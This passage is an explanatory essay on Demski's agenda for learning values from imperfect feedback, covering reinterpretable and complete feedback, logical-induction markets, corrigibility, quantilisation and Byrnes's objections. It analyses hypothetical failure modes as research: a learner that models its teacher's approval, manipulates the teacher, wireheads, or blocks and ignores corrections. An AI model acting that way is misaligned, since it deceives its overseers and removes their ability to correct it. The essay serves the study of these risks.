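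Demski's main example is how children learn a language. The adults around a child make mistakes, the grammar rules they can state have exceptions, and even fluent speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence. Each of these sources is evidence about correct English, but none defines it. Children still learn to tell mistakes from correct usage.

Demski concludes that a learner should not treat any kind of feedback as certain. Teachers can help by expressing doubt. Suppose the bridge system has detected signs of a crack and gives a pier a 10 percent chance of being sound, while the engineer is fairly confident it is sound. In a *Jeffrey update*, she names a new probability, say 90 percent, and the learner adopts it regardless of what it believed before. With *virtual evidence*, she states only how strong her evidence is. If she puts it at 9 to 1 in favour, the learner's odds go from 1:9 to 1:1, a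 probability of 50 percent. In both cases, later evidence can still show that she was wrong.

Expressing doubt doesn't correct a mistake that the teacher repeats. If the learner treats three approvals of the same pier at 9 to 1 as independent, they multiply to 729 to 1, even if the teacher gave all three from the same spot on the bank. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski writes that systematic biases require *reinterpretable feedback*, which means the learner can revise its interpretation of earlier feedback. It might discover that a teacher's judgement gets worse just before lunch, or that people sometimes use "weird" to mean "unusual" and sometimes to mean "bad".

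### Correcting the meaning of 10,000 labels

Suppose the engineer has labelled 10,000 bridges and learns that some of those she approved were cracked. She can't relabel them, because she doesn't know which ones they are, but she can tell the learner how reliable her approvals were.

| What the feedback is about | What the engineer tells the learner | What the learner revises |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge | "The bridge by the mill is cracked." | One label |
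| The meaning of her labels | "From the bank, I can judge only what is above the waterline." | Every approval she gave from the bank |
| How to find out what labels mean | "Before relying on an approval, check what the teacher could see." | Approvals by other engineers, at night or of buried foundations |

The correction in the middle row is at the second level. A learner that can detect cracks can use it to identify the wrong labels, which the engineer could not do.

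This feedback also removes the teacher-model hypothesis's advantage in fitting the data. With 200 predictable mistakes, that advantage was 1,414 bits, because the mistakes were noise under the intended hypothesis. The intended hypothesis now predicts all 200 mistakes when the learner combines it with the rule that the engineer approves a bridge unless she sees a fault. But the teacher-model hypothesis fits the labels just as well, and the engineer has not yet told the learner that "success" means something other than her approval.

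### Learning at every level

Training adjusts a learner to reduce a *loss function*, a formula that measures how badly it is doing. Designers who can't define a good bridge can have the learner infer the definition from labels, but then they need a loss function for that inference. If the learner has to learn that loss function too, they need another one for learning how to learn. Yudkowsky (2017) noted in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* that a simple rule might in principle extract complicated goals from the right data, but that nobody had proposed a realistic one.

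Demski thinks each higher level of feedback helps, but he doesn't expect designers to find a perfect loss function at any level, so he wants the learner to keep learning at all of them. People can give explicit feedback at only a few levels, so what the learner learns at one must carry over to the others. For example, a learner told not to confuse a favourable label with a sound bridge should also not confuse a favourable rating of its interpretation with a correct one.

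He also wants *process-level feedback*, in which people judge how the learner reached an answer. The engineer could object to a correct verdict on a pier because the learner reached it by predicting what she would say. In a standard Bayesian learner, she could do this by deleting the hypothesis responsible, but the learner would not generalise from the deletion. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.2 to the intended hypothesis and 0.4 each to "what the engineer would say from the bank" and "what she would say from a boat". If she deletes the bank hypothesis, the learner rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The intended hypothesis rises to 0.33, but the boat hypothesis, which has nearly the same fault, rises to 0.67.

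A second component could learn from her deletions which kinds of hypothesis are bad. But nobody would be correcting that component, and Demski sees no reason to expect its hypotheses to be safer. He wants feedback to reach the whole process, including the part that handles feedback. In the comments on *Four Motivations*, he explains why this is hard to formalise. Hypotheses would have to cover how to evaluate hypotheses, so how much the learner trusts a hypothesis could depend on how much it already trusts that hypothesis. When an observation raised or lowered the credibility of one hypothesis, that change would in turn raise or lower the credibility of others. Demski suspects that this violates Bayes' law. He does not think the problem must take many years to solve, but he warns that easy solutions to the separate requirements may not work together.

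### Partial and complete feedback

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a judge who likes a cake's chocolate shavings and ganache but wants more cherries, and writes down only "4/5". The baker would learn more from a comment about the cherries than from the score. But the comment would still be about the cake, so the baker still wouldn't know whether to aim to make a good cake or to please the judge.

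In a 2024 essay from the sequence *Pointing at Normativity*, Demski calls feedback *partial* if people can give it on only some of the statements that a learner's hypotheses are about. In reinforcement learning, the learner observes rewards and sensory data, and everything else in its hypotheses is there to help predict them. The engineer who gives the rewards therefore can't use them to refute the hypothesis that whatever she will reward is good. If she punishes the learner for flattering her, the hypothesis implies that flattery is bad because she punishes it. According to Demski, feedback restricted to answers likewise can't rule out the human simulator hypothesis.

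With *complete* feedback, the teacher can also judge the hypotheses. The engineer could tell the learner directly that a cracked bridge is a failure even if she approves it, which she could not convey by judging imagined bridges. She would have to limit this correction to questions whose answers don't depend on her, since the learner should still consult her taste when it chooses the paint.

Demski explains the idea using *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to statements by simulating a market. Programs called *traders* buy and sell shares in statements, the prices serve as probabilities, and traders that bet well gain money and influence. Feedback is complete if the teacher can add any trader to the market. Suppose one trader buys ten shares in "bridge 17 is a success" because it expects the engineer to approve the bridge. The engineer can add a trader that works out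 the first one's purchase and sells ten shares in the same statement, cancelling its effect. Demski adds that designers could let the teacher change traders' influence directly.

One commenter asked for the mathematics and for ordinary reinforcement learning to be described in these terms. Demski agreed that the explanation was inadequate. The essay had begun as a private message, and he thought the idea deserved a better write-up.

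### Legitimate feedback

Demski presents completeness as a weak form of *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it. A corrigible learner might act on corrections before it receives them. If it expects the engineer to tell it that standing still is best, it will stop at once. She can avoid this by planning to say instead that it should stand still from the moment she speaks.

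The learner could also expect a correction that it would cause itself. The bridge system might foresee that, after a week of its arguments, the engineer will tell it to count heaps of girders as bridges. Demski wants the learner to accept all the feedback it has already received, but to trust future feedback only if it is *legitimate*. Feedback that the learner would obtain by manipulating people is not legitimate, and the learner should work to keep its feedback free of such manipulation. People would have to teach it which feedback is legitimate.

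Even then, a hypothesis could gain influence by leading the learner to manipulate its teacher into endorsing that hypothesis. Demski treats this as a separate problem, which the teacher must handle by giving feedback against such hypotheses.

Demski leaves two technical questions open. One is what designers can prove about learning from complete feedback. *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method that considers every possible program as an explanation, has guarantees about predicting observations. These don't cover the hidden parts of its explanations, such as whether the word "success" refers to bridges or to approval. Complete feedback needs guarantees for those parts too, and he thinks a modified version of logical induction could supply them.

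The other question is whether a learner can avoid both manipulating its teacher and blocking her feedback. If it values all future feedback equally, it has a reason to manipulate her into giving feedback that is easy to satisfy. If it rejects feedback it considers illegitimate, it has a reason to modify itself so that such feedback can never affect it. For example, if it wrongly decides that a diver has manipulated the engineer, it might block the engineer's correction about the crack and any later attempt to tell it that the diver was honest.

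### Byrnes's objections

In the comments, Byrnes objected that logical induction is about beliefs, while corrigibility is about desires. Demski answered that the market can also contain variables that represent desires. Byrnes thought these would be expectations about what will happen, including what the system itself will do, so changing one would be more like changing a habit than a desire. Demski replied that the same complaint would apply to any program that stores the expected value of a state as a number, including one that successfully solves mazes.

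Byrnes's more practical worry was that if a person edits a system while it is still being trained, further training may counteract the edit. This could happen when training changes the system to reduce a loss L and the edit increases L. He took Demski to be suggesting edits such as giving a system false beliefs about bioweapons, which would conflict with training it to predict accurately.

The bridge system could have this problem if a single output has to match the engineer's labels and also indicate whether a pier is sound. When she rejects the teacher-model hypothesis, the system's error rises on the 200 cracked bridges, and further training pushes it back towards her answers. The conflict disappears if the system represents her answer and the state of the pier separately, because it can then predict that she will approve a pier that it represents as cracked. Demski has acknowledged, though,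 that the desired model may predict the feedback less accurately than a model of the mechanism that produces it, and he wants process-level feedback to outweigh this disadvantage.

Byrnes had no objection to feedback that chooses among equally accurate predictions. If a system acts on its predictions about itself, either "I will stand up" or "I will stay seated" comes true if the system predicts it. Training for accuracy doesn't favour either, so people can choose between them without working against that training. Byrnes would describe this as choosing the system's preferences.

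They also disagreed about how widely the argument for complete feedback applies. Demski argued that even a system trained only on what is true or false can learn to use its predictions as actions, because any sufficiently rich set of hypotheses includes some that do this. Byrnes replied that a powerful system doesn't need such a rich set for its model of the world, and that designers could restrict that model to something like a Bayes net and put the system's goals elsewhere.

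He then asked whether observation-utility agents don't already solve wireheading and manipulation, at least in principle. The exchange ended there, but Demski had already written in *Stable Pointers to Value II* that such agents leave the hard problem of wireheading open. An agent whose current utility function favoured sound bridges would have no reason to deceive the engineer about cracks. But the designers still have to obtain that function from her answers, and the agent could instead learn to value her approval and judge every plan by it.

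### Does the regress end?

Demski claims that complete feedback is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. He argues that partial feedback always leaves some bad hypotheses that nobody can refute. A learner with partial feedback might still adopt the right hypothesis because it is simpler, as Wentworth hopes, but if the system fails, people have no way to correct it.

To use a complete interface, the teacher has to be able to recognise bad hypotheses. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski considers this unrealistic without powerful tools for understanding what goes on inside a model. If people can judge only very simple examples, the learner has to generalise from them to hypotheses that nobody can read. It may also have to run a dangerous hypothesis to evaluate it, and giving the hypothesis a low probability doesn't make running it safe.

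The engineer can also be wrong at the second level. After thirty years in the job, she may sincerely tell the learner that her inspections from the bank are reliable. A wrong label misleads the learner about one bridge, but this mistake makes it trust all 200 wrong labels more. One commenter on the agenda doubted that people can give good feedback at high levels, because when thinking in the abstract they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. The engineer, for example, might withdraw her claim if someone showed her a photograph of one cracked pier under muddy water.

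Whether more levels of feedback help depends on how the engineer's mistakes at one level relate to those at the next. Suppose each round of correction removes half of the learner's misinterpretations and introduces new ones in 0.5 percent of cases. An error rate of 2 percent then falls to 1.5, then 1.25, and eventually settles at 1 percent. Further rounds change nothing, so the regress ends with some error remaining. If the engineer never thinks about what lies underwater when giving feedback at any level, her mistake about cracks remains. Her feedback about her own reliability helps only when it draws on information her labels did not, such as a diver's report.

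A 2021 review by Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman examined three ways the agenda might stop the regress. First, the learner could learn to translate feedback into what people really mean, but the reviewers thought this only restated the problem, because no feedback about the translation is fully reliable either. Second, the learner could apply one insight, such as a preference for simple explanations, at every level, but something would then have to judge how well it applied that insight. Third, a single level could accept feedback about itself, but the result would then depend heavily on the learner's initial assumptions, and different learners that examined themselves might reach different conclusions.

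The reviewers found none of these satisfying, but did not expect a research agenda to include solutions to the problems it raises. They also objected to the language example because journalism and fiction have different standards, so there may be no single ideal of correct English for a learner to approach. This objection matters less for whether a bridge's piers are cracked, which doesn't depend on anyone's standards, than for what people want from the bridge.

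Demski's own attempt to end the regress builds on quantilisation, which means choosing at random among options that look good. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, people supply an initial collection of question-answering systems and a way of scoring them. The systems chosen in each round provide the candidates and the scoring for the next, until another round would change nothing. The first round uses people's feedback literally, so people always influence the result. Later rounds can change how that feedback is interpreted, for instance by discounting approvals given from the bank.

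He then lists reasons to doubt the design. If a fraction c of the initial options would be catastrophic, and the method chooses among the top fraction q, the risk is at most c/q. With c at one in a million and q at 1 percent, the bound is one in 10,000 after one round and one in 100 after two. After three it reaches 1, so it guarantees nothing. The true risk could stay low if each round became much better at detecting catastrophes, but Demski doesn't know how to show that it would. He also expects there to be many coherent systems of values other than the intended one, and once the process had drifted towards one of them, judgments based on it would keep supporting it.

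People's influence on the result is also less secure in practice than in the idealised design, where they give all their feedback before the first round. Real training would have to take in new feedback after the learner has begun to reinterpret what people tell it. Demski warns that the learner could easily start to ignore people on important matters where it is sure they are mistaken. Sometimes it would be right to ignore them, as when it has detected a crack and the engineer insists from the bank that the pier is sound. But a learner that has drifted towards the wrong values would reject her correction just as confidently, and she could not tell the two cases apart without sending down a diver.
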